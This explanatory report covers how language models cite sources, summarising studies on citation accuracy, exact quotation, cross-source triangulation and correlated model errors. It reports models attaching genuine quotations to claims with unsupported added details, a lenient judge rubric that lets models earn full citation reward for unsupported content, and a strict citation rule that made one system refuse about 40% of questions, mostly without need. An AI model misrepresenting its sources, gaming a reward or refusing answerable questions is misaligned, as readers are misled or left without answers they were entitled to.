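*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared writing citations along with the text and adding them afterwards. Nearly all the methods used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored the citations against the correct ones in four datasets. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's citations that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct citations that it gave). "Coverage" is the proportion of the correct citations present in the response.

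The table compares the most advanced method of each kind.

| Dataset | Cited while writing: correctness | Coverage | Cited afterwards: correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |
| ALCE (open questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |

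Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing while writing is consistently more precise and citing afterwards more complete, but only one of their four datasets, FEVER, clearly shows this trade-off. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored higher for both correctness and coverage, and on the other two datasets the correctness scores were almost the same. Even on FEVER, the difference was much smaller between two simpler methods that also used search. Citing while writing scored 77% for correctness and 70% for coverage, and citing afterwards scored 67% and 75%.

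The 27% is also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, yet the method with 27% coverage on FEVER had 88% recall. The two methods differed in more than their order, because the one that cited afterwards also searched repeatedly and verified its citations.

Two university library staff members checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. They found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of responses when citations were added afterwards and in 69% when they were written alongside the text. This favours citing afterwards, but both figures are averages over methods of very different quality.

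Whether a system used search often mattered more than whether it wrote citations with the text or added them afterwards. On FEVER, adding search raised the correctness of citations written with the text from 27% to 77%. ALCE was an exception, because the highest correctness (88%) came from a method that added citations afterwards without search.

### Answers that need two sources

A model can answer correctly from several documents and cite only one of them. In an example from Buchmann and Gurevych, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. The answer needs two documents, one stating that Kinshasa is the capital and another reporting a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Buchmann and Gurevych call it a "citation failure" when the answer is right but the cited evidence is incomplete, and a "response failure" when the documents don't support the answer at all.

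The researchers tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, usually giving them 20 documents. The table shows the share of the necessary documents that some of these models cited on questions they answered correctly.

| Model | One document needed (RepliQA) | Two to four needed (MuSiQue) | News questions, usually two needed (NeoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41% | 14% | 9% |
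| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 54% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87% | 94% |

When an answer needed only one source, all but the smallest models nearly always found it. When it needed several, most models cited too few, and their additional citations were less accurate, except those from the GPT models.

Models were most likely to cite the document that contained the answer word for word. They more often left out documents needed for an earlier step, such as the one identifying Kinshasa as the capital. Most models did better on questions about the time between two events, where neither document states the answer, than on two-step questions where one document does. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the answer, models cite it instead of the others. This fits the earlier finding by Wallat and colleagues that a model will cite an irrelevant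 passage if it contains the right words.

To improve the citations, Buchmann and Gurevych gave each document a score that combined three kinds of evidence:

- how likely the model was to cite the document
- how much attention the model paid to it while writing the answer
- how well a search program matched it to the question and answer

They learned the weight of each from training examples and cited the highest-scoring documents. They tested this on six models, and each model's average score rose by at least 5% in relative terms. The improvement held in all but one combination of model and dataset.

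The test leaves out part of the problem, because the researchers set the number of documents to cite for each dataset or question. In ordinary use, a system would have to decide how many sources an answer needs, and citing too few was one of the main failures. The method also changes only the citations, so an invented date would stay in the text.

### Why software can check a quotation but not a sentence

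Software can check a quotation with certainty because it only has to find one string of characters inside another, such as "Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs" in the text of the Harrow page.

The same search cannot check a sentence in the model's own words. "After repairs lasting 14 months, Harrow Bridge is open again" appears nowhere on the page, although the page supports it. A person, or a verifier that can be wrong, has to compare the meanings to decide whether the page supports the sentence.

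Suppose a system must attach a quotation to each sentence, and it produces this pair:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Harrow Bridge reopened in March 2024 after 14 months of repairs. |
| Quotation | "Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs" |

The quotation is exact, so it passes the check. The date in the sentence is still unsupported, but the software missed this because it compared only the quotation with the page.

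An exact quotation can also mislead when the words around it are left out. If the page had read, "The mayor wrongly announced that Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs", the same quotation would have passed.

### Forcing a model to quote exactly

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a framework called FullCite, in which a model follows each claim with a document's identifier and a quotation from it. They compared three ways of getting the quotations right:

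- **Prompting:** the instructions ask for exact quotations, and nothing enforces them.
- **Constrained decoding:** while the model is writing a quotation, software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the cited document.
- **Repair:** the model writes freely, and software replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document, provided the two share enough words.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three sets of questions. They scored how closely the quotations matched the passages marked as evidence, with 100 as a perfect score.

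| Method | ASQA (general knowledge): Qwen / Gemma | BioASQ (biomedicine): Qwen / Gemma | ExpertQA (32 fields): Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 12.8 / 12.4 | 6.2 / 28.8 | 5.6 / 16.0 |
| Constrained decoding | 55.1 / 30.0 | 17.4 / 20.8 | 27.2 / 27.3 |
| Repair | 61.9 / 41.8 | 24.2 / 20.9 | 28.4 / 30.1 |

Enforcing exact quotations helped in most cases, but the scores stayed low because an exact quotation can come from the wrong part of the document. Some low-scoring quotations may still have supported their claims, since the same fact can appear outside the marked passage.

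A system that wrote its answer first and then searched for matching sentences scored 75.1 on ASQA, better than any version of FullCite. But ASQA supplied an average of only 1.6 documents per question, so there was little to search. The same system scored 16.8 on BioASQ.

The models also disproportionately cited the documents that came first in their input. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread.

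### Genuine quotations beside unsupported details

*Verifiable by Construction* provides the clearest evidence on how well exact quotations support the claims beside them. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes care, using sections from four clinical guidelines. Each claim had to include a short quotation copied from one of those sections. Software checked that the quotation was genuine, allowing for small differences in formatting, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether it supported the whole claim.

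Across all the models, 7,049 claims had at least one genuine quotation.

| How the quotation relates to the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the whole claim | 3,902 | 55.4% |
| Leaves out something the claim adds | 2,725 | 38.7% |
| Is weaker or narrower than the claim | 420 | 6.0% |
| Contradicts the claim | 2 | 0.03% |

Of the 420 overstatements, 293 made a recommendation stronger, 115 applied it to more people than the quotation did, and 12 presented an association as a cause. Additions were more than six times as common as overstatements. In one addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation recommended telling her about aspirin but didn't mention when to start.

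Most of these additions were probably not invented. The researchers had a model search the sections again for the missing information, and in 2,453 of 2,607 cases (94%) it returned a passage that software confirmed was in the guidelines. But nobody independently checked that those passages supported the claims, so the share of additions with real support could be lower.

The table shows how this affects six of the models. All the figures are shares of the model's claims.

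| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Fully supported after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but they were often too short to support the whole sentence they accompanied. They fully supported 59% of claims under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 words or more. Sentence length doesn't explain the whole difference between models, because GPT-5.4 did better at every length.

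The verdicts also depend on the verifier. Grok 4.3 accepted 54% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims, whereas DeepSeek accepted 74%.

The original prompt asked for a "short" passage, and a revised prompt asked instead for one that supported every point in the claim. Among claims with a genuine quotation, this raised the share with full support for every model, by 11 percentage points on average, and made the quotations about 27% longer.

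The comparison makes the new prompt look slightly better than it was. The researchers had run the original prompt three times and used the first run as the baseline, which happened to be the worst of the three for ten models. The share of all claims that were fully supported rose by an average of 9 points over the first run, but by only 7 over the average of the three.

FullCite and the clinical system both had the model write the claim before the quotation. Because a model generates text from left to right, the quotation can't influence a claim that is already written. Putting the quotation first might discourage the model from adding to what the source says, but neither experiment tested this.

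### Citation features from model providers

Some AI providers now build citations into the services they sell to software developers. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature that splits each document into sentences before Claude answers. Claude refers to particular sentences in its answer, and software copies out their text, so Claude can't misquote them.

The software developer Simon Willison calls this approach "deterministic quoting", a term he credits to Matt Yeung. He notes that it was hard to build before Anthropic offered it.

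In May 2026, Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantees that the cited passage exists. The documentation also describes the passages as supporting each claim, but it lists no step that checks whether they do. In the bridge example, the feature could return an exact copy of the sentence about 14 months of repairs beside a claim that includes March 2024.

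The feature also doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. When developers use it to extract particular facts from a document, Anthropic tells them to check that each fact has a value and at least one citation, because neither is guaranteed.

Developers can supply a document's title and background information separately from its text, and Claude can read these but can't cite them. This may be a particular problem for dates, because if the publication date is only in the background information, Claude could use it correctly but have no passage to cite.

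Other providers return less of the source. According to OpenAI's documentation, citations from its web search tool include the page's address, its title and the citation's position in the answer. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* documentation describes links between parts of an answer and the sources retrieved for it.

| Service | What identifies the source | Does the citation include text from the source? |
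|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | The document and the position of the passage in it | Yes, the exact passage |
| OpenAI, web search | Address and title | No |
| OpenAI, files | File name | No |
| Google Cloud, web search | Address, title and domain | No |
| Google Cloud, other document collections | Address and title | Yes, the retrieved text |

Google's service used to include a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that a source supported a claim. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, Google Cloud tells developers that the list of scores is empty and that they should ignore it.

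A developer who receives an exact passage can at least show it beside the sentence that cites it. The reader can then compare the sentence with one or two lines instead of a whole page, and a missing date is much easier to notice.

### Training models to cite what supports them

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to improve its citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested three search agents that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers, regardless of citations. On four datasets, it compared each agent with the model it was built from, measuring how often each cited a passage for something it had not taken from that passage. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, the agent's rate was 3 percentage points higher.

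Directly rewarding a model for citations that support its sentences works better. When Pham and colleagues trained a model this way, the share of sentences that human annotators judged unsupported fell by about a quarter. Some developers also try to stop a model from raising its score with extra citations. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which covers medical questions, limits how much a model can search, so that it has fewer passages to cite. *RSAT* (2026), which covers questions about tables, rewards a model when the cells it cites support each step of its reasoning, and discourages it from citing every cell.

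A lenient definition of support can also reward the wrong behaviour. *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its judge to rate a statement "fully supported" if *most* of its information comes from the source, and "partially supported" if more than half is supported but a small part is missing or contradicted. The sentence "Harrow Bridge reopened in March 2024 after 14 months of repairs" fits both descriptions. If the judge chooses the first, the model gets full marks even though it added an unsupported date. Another 40% of the citation reward depends on how the citations are structured, which a model can get right whatever the page contains.

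### Leaving a claim uncited or declining to answer

Instead of citing something for every sentence, a system can leave a claim uncited, omit it or decline to answer. GopherCite, an early system described in *RAGSmith*, learned to quote its evidence and to decline to answer when it had too little.

The system needs a way to decide when to abstain. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) proposes using the model's attention while it writes a clinical summary. The method treats a sentence as well grounded if the attention is concentrated on a few passages, and as suspect if the attention is spread thinly. This takes little extra computation because the model computes its attention anyway, but a model can attend closely to a passage and still misreport it.

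Under FullCite's strict rule, if a model failed to produce a valid citation after several attempts, the system replied that it couldn't answer from the documents. This happened for about 40% of the ASQA questions, even though Yeginbergen and colleagues had tried to remove questions whose documents lacked direct evidence. Many of these refusals were therefore probably unnecessary.

The retries may have made matters worse. With constrained decoding, the system raised the temperature after each failure, from 0.7 to 1.2 and then higher. A higher temperature makes token choices more random, which is unlikely to help a model that is failing to follow a format.

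The answers also got worse on ASQA, where their overlap with the reference answers fell from 26.7 out of 100 with prompting to 15.3 with repair and 12.5 with constrained decoding. But on BioASQ questions with short factual answers, overlap rose from 42.2 with prompting to more than 52 with either of the stricter methods. So requiring evidence doesn't always make answers less complete, but it can when the system treats a formatting failure as a lack of evidence.

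None of this shows whether a model declines at the right times. The clinical models in *Verifiable by Construction* were also allowed to decline, but GPT-4o mini wrote every question from a section of the guidelines, so nearly all the questions should have been answerable. A proper test would include questions that the documents can't answer, and count both unnecessary refusals and answers that should have been refusals.

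In the clinical results, Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and its quotations fully supported 244 of them. A strict rule that deleted every claim without full support from its quotation would remove the other 414. For 316 of those, though, the second search found the missing evidence in sections the model had already received, so a system that looked for a better quotation before deleting a claim could keep most of the 414.

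## What does comparison with independent sources add?

A source check shows whether a page supports a claim, but the page may be wrong. In the September audit of health overviews, how well the citations supported an answer was almost unrelated to its medical accuracy. Triangulation tests accuracy more directly by comparing the claim with other sources that did not get it from the first one.

Comparison with independent sources also helps when the cited page lacks the information needed to check a claim. The Harrow Bridge page gives no reopening date, but a county notice or a dated local newspaper report could settle whether the bridge reopened in March 2024.

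| Result of the search | The words "in March 2024" | The citation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed: the notice gives 12 March 2024 | Keep them | Cite the notice for the date and the original page for the 14 months |
| Contradicted: a reporter describes the reopening on 7 May 2024 | Change them to "in May 2024" | Cite the newspaper for the date |
| Nothing found | Delete them, or keep them and flag them as unverified | Give the date no citation |

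The correction in the second row is easy because the cited page never gave a date. If the page had given March, the citation would be accurate but the date would still be in doubt. The writer would then have to work out which source was more likely to be right, or give both dates.

Failing to find a claim in independent sources is stronger evidence against it when those sources would normally have recorded it. If the county publishes a notice for every reopening and has none for March, a March reopening date is probably wrong. Finding no mention of Dana Cole is much weaker evidence of an error, because local reports often don't name the engineer.

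### Counting origins instead of pages

Ten pages can give the same date because they all took it from one county press release. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for spotting this. A model traces each source to its "evidence root", the interview, measurement, dataset or other work that produced the evidence. Two outlets share a root if one paraphrases the other without gathering facts of its own. An article stating that "multiple outlets report" something adds no root. The cited sources pass if they have at least two roots between them.

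By this rule, the county's notice, its social media post and a newspaper article based on the notice count as one source, and a reporter who watched the first cars cross the bridge counts as a second.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on the claim. Suppose two reporters attend a press conference at which the mayor gives the wrong date for a bridge's reopening. Their reports are independent evidence of what the mayor said, but not of when the bridge reopened, because both got the date from the mayor.

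### What is a second source worth?

Bayes' rule gives the value of each new source:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose the March date is as likely to be right as wrong, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Suppose also that a local source has a 0.9 probability of containing that date if the date is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The source is nine times as likely to contain the date if it is right, so finding it there raises the odds to 9 to 1. Finding it in a second, independent source of the same quality multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1.

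| Evidence for the date | Odds that it is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One source | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two independent sources | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Two sources, with a 10% chance that the second copied the first | 43 to 1 | 97.7% |
| Two sources, with a 50% chance that the second copied the first | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two sources, and the second certainly copied the first | 9 to 1 | 90% |

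In the fourth row, the second source has a one-in-ten chance of having copied. If it copied, it is certain to repeat the date, and otherwise it states the date at the usual rate. The probability that it states the date is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 if the date is right and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the date is wrong. The second source multiplies the odds by 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8, instead of 9, so the chance of copying nearly halves the final odds.

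Simple counting rules miss these middle cases. Counting both reports in full gives 81 to 1, and discarding one as a duplicate gives 9 to 1. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several such rules with the exact Bayesian answer at four levels of dependence.

The factor of nine is only an example. Two independent sources that both get a date wrong will often give different wrong dates, so agreement on an exact day can raise the odds by much more. A page that repeats whatever it finds is about as likely to state a false date as a true one, so its agreement leaves the odds almost unchanged.

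### Wire copy, Wikipedia and AI-written pages

News agencies sell the same story to many newspapers, which may print it word for word or rewrite it slightly. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how repeated reports affect language models. The researchers invented people and news outlets, then asked four models whether to accept false claims about those people. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims, but Gemini Flash accepted 93% after a single report.

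Two models that the researchers ran locally accepted many more of the claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, even with a note that the reports shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account. It also accepted only 61 of 80 false claims when the three reports were identical, but all 80 when their wording differed. A lightly rewritten agency story could therefore pass for several sources unless something reveals its origin. In the experiment, the researchers disclosed the shared source, but an ordinary checker would have to find it.

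Telling models to ignore repetition helps only partly. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models from three families with a prompt to assess each source's credibility and not let simple repetition influence their choice. The prompt weakened their bias towards repeated information, but only the largest Llama model then consistently followed its usual ranking of sources.

One clinical trial can produce several medical papers, much as one wire story can appear in several newspapers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much weight to evidence from the same trial. One of its prompts tells the verifier to group papers by trial before judging the claim, and to treat further reports of a trial as added detail instead of independent confirmation.

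Pages copied from Wikipedia have the same weakness. If an editor enters the wrong reopening date, other sites may copy it, and another editor may later cite one of those sites. The date then falsely appears to have outside support. The edit history can reveal the loop if the date was in the Wikipedia article before it appeared on the cited page.

AI-written pages are harder to trace because they may name no source or invent one. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Josh Richman lists five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A chatbot that cited one of those articles for a quotation could pass a source check, because the quotation does appear in the article. Finding the same quotation on a second AI-written site would add little, since that site may have copied the first.

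### Asking several models

Asking three chatbots the same question may not provide three independent sources, because the models have learned from much of the same text and may also find the same pages when they search.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which may explain part of this agreement. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so they may be less useful as checks on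 each other.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is much like checking a claim against a source. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and found an average correlation of 0.391 between two models' errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

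effective votes = models / (1 + (models − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.01% of the time when unanimous. Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings, because the people also disagreed about many of the sentences.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the formula becomes:

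both accept = 0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

If two models' errors were independent, 4% of false claims would be accepted by both. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read models' verdicts from their internal activations, and found average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. Those correlations would raise the share of false claims accepted by both models to 9.8% within families and 8.2% between them. The measured shares were 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

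Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "Harrow Bridge reopened before April 2024" and "Harrow Bridge reopened in April 2024 or later". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement.

Using different models also offers little protection when they all read the same bad pages. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), models from three companies received only corrupted documents. Their agreement score was 0.96, but they were wrong 99% of the time.

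Agreement is more useful when a wrong answer could take many forms. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) looked up model-generated references and found matches for 16.5% of titles that only one model cited, 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. Two models seldom invent the same title, but they can easily choose the same wrong option out of three. The study checked whether the references exist, not whether they support a claim.

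Mathematics may work similarly, since a problem has many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was a better guide to the right solution than one model's agreement with itself. By the same reasoning, three chatbots independently naming Dana Cole would be stronger evidence than all three choosing March from a list of four months. Their agreement would mean very little, though, if they had all read the same page.

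### Accurate citations to unsuitable pages

A page can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models rely on the wrong kind of source. Ten models with search each answered 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The researchers could evaluate 761,495 of the resulting citations.

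GPT-4o mini classified the question, the source and the match between the sentence and the page. Each citation then received three scores.

| Test | Example of a failure | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence reflect the page? | The page doesn't contain the claim | 30.6% |
| Is this type of source suitable for the subject? | A personal blog for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Does the page's purpose fit the question? | An advertisement for a factual question | 5.1% |

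Seo and colleagues use "verified misguidance" for a real, accessible source that fails any of these tests. The term therefore includes ordinary unsupported citations as well as accurate citations to unsuitable pages. The second kind, which failed only the suitability test, made up 19.8% of all citations and almost three-quarters of those to unsuitable sources. Checking only whether the page supports the sentence would not have caught them.

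Models that did well on one test often did badly on another. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the cited page in 42.3%. Claude Haiku's figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Models from the same company had similar results for suitability, which suggests that the search system affects the choice of page more than the language model does.

The suitability score comes from a fixed table of subjects and source types, which specialists reviewed. A blog by a leading cardiologist can therefore fail, while an official page that is years out of date can pass. The researchers also could not retrieve about 42% of the cited pages, many of them on forums. They consider their rates conservative because forums are often unsuitable sources.

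### An invented disease

Bixonimania shows how a claim can have a supporting source and still be false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented this eye condition to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to blue light.

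An answer that cited one of the preprints could have passed a check against the most relevant passage, because that passage would describe the disease just as the answer did. Reading the whole paper was a better test, because at least one of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up, and the team had planted jokes such as funding from the "Galactic Triad".

Counting the pages that mentioned the fictitious disease would have made it look more real, but the two posts and two preprints all came from one team. Later mentions added no evidence unless their authors had examined patients. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) records that the journal *Cureus* withdrew a dermatology paper over three irrelevant references, one of them about the disease. The paper's authors disagreed with the decision.

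Someone who looked for an independent case report or a medical textbook entry on the condition would have found none. That would be strong evidence that the condition wasn't real, since it was supposedly caused by something as common as looking at screens.

Reports about the experiment can also come from the same source. Smithsonian magazine took the chatbots' answers from an article in *Nature*, so the two publications count as one source for those quotations.

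### False quotations in an edited book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, came out in May 2026 with quotations its subjects had never said. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research and editing. He later said he had marked the material from AI in his notes and sent it to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher.

*I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Dead links and false identifiers were easy to catch, but some errors that read smoothly survived. By Rosenbaum's count, 26 quotations did not hold up. Repeated editing can improve a manuscript without adding independent evidence, because the editors may all be reading the same false quotation. A fact-checker may also assume the author copied a quotation exactly and check only the facts around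 it.

The problem emerged when a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of one quotation. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words attributed to her, and Rosenbaum contacted her to confirm a replacement. The researcher Meredith Broussard's words came from an interview, but the book cited one of her own books, so that quotation needed only a corrected citation.

Kirkus Reviews' *New Book on AI Contains Fake AI-Generated Quotes* relays the *Times* report, so it isn't a second source for its findings. Rosenbaum's admission is better confirmation, although his explanation of how the errors arose is his own account of a damaging mistake.

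### Do readers look elsewhere?

Professional fact-checkers often judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it to see what others say about it, a habit called lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University compared 10 professional fact-checkers with 10 historians and 25 Stanford students. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and often trusted its official-looking logo or address. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and reached better conclusions in much less time.

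People can learn lateral reading. In a later study led by Wineburg, high-school students who had six lessons in it improved more than students in ordinary classes. Both studies predate AI search. A reader who searches in a new tab may now first see an AI summary that relies on the page they just left.

People rarely open the links in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed a summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Many searches don't need checking, so these figures don't show how often people verify a claim that matters to them.

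Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In a study that Seo and colleagues cite, Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but because checking was their choice, they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

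### Software that compares sources

*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for evidence on both sides of a claim. It searches several sources for the claim and for its negation, removes sentences that both searches return, and gives the rest to a language model. Read literally, the paper's formula removes every copy of a shared sentence instead of keeping one. This could discard the best evidence, because searches for "reopened in March" and "did not reopen in March" may both find the sentence that gives the reopening date.

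Other software estimates how independent sources are. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives sources less weight if they share authors or institutions or are closely linked by citations. When one source cites another for a claim, the system also fetches the cited source and checks whether it supports the claim. These signals work better for scientific papers than for news, since two newspapers with no staff in common may print the same press release.

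A chatbot may not use a correct source even when one is online. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims in circulation, and multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on the subject.

### Cost, single sources and conflicts

Triangulation takes more work than a source check because someone has to find new documents and trace their origins. An average AI Overview contains about 13 claims, so checking each against two independent sources would take 26 comparisons, though one document could cover several claims. It makes sense to start with claims that would do harm if wrong and claims that the cited page doesn't address.

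AI is reducing the work involved in comparing claims with independent sources. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, reports that his AI agent checked 82 photographs from X overnight. He reviewed the results and considered them far better than most people could produce. Many relied on older fact-checks, which saves time but means the new check isn't independent of the old one and may repeat its mistakes.

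Some facts have only one source. For example, the county may hold the only record of who led the Harrow Bridge repairs, and every article that names the engineer may depend on it. More searching would then find only more articles that repeat the county's record. The honest course is to cite the county and attribute the claim to it in the sentence, as in "According to the county, Dana Cole led the repairs."

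Sources can also conflict. If one source makes the March date nine times likelier and an equally good, independent source makes it nine times less likely, the odds return to where they started:

1 × 9 × 1/9 = 1

If a county notice and a newspaper give different dates for a bridge's reopening, a third source could show which date is right, but reading the first two more closely may resolve the disagreement. The notice might give the day in March when the bridge reopened to pedestrians, and the newspaper the day in May when it reopened to cars. Both dates would then be right, and the summary should state which reopening its date refers to.
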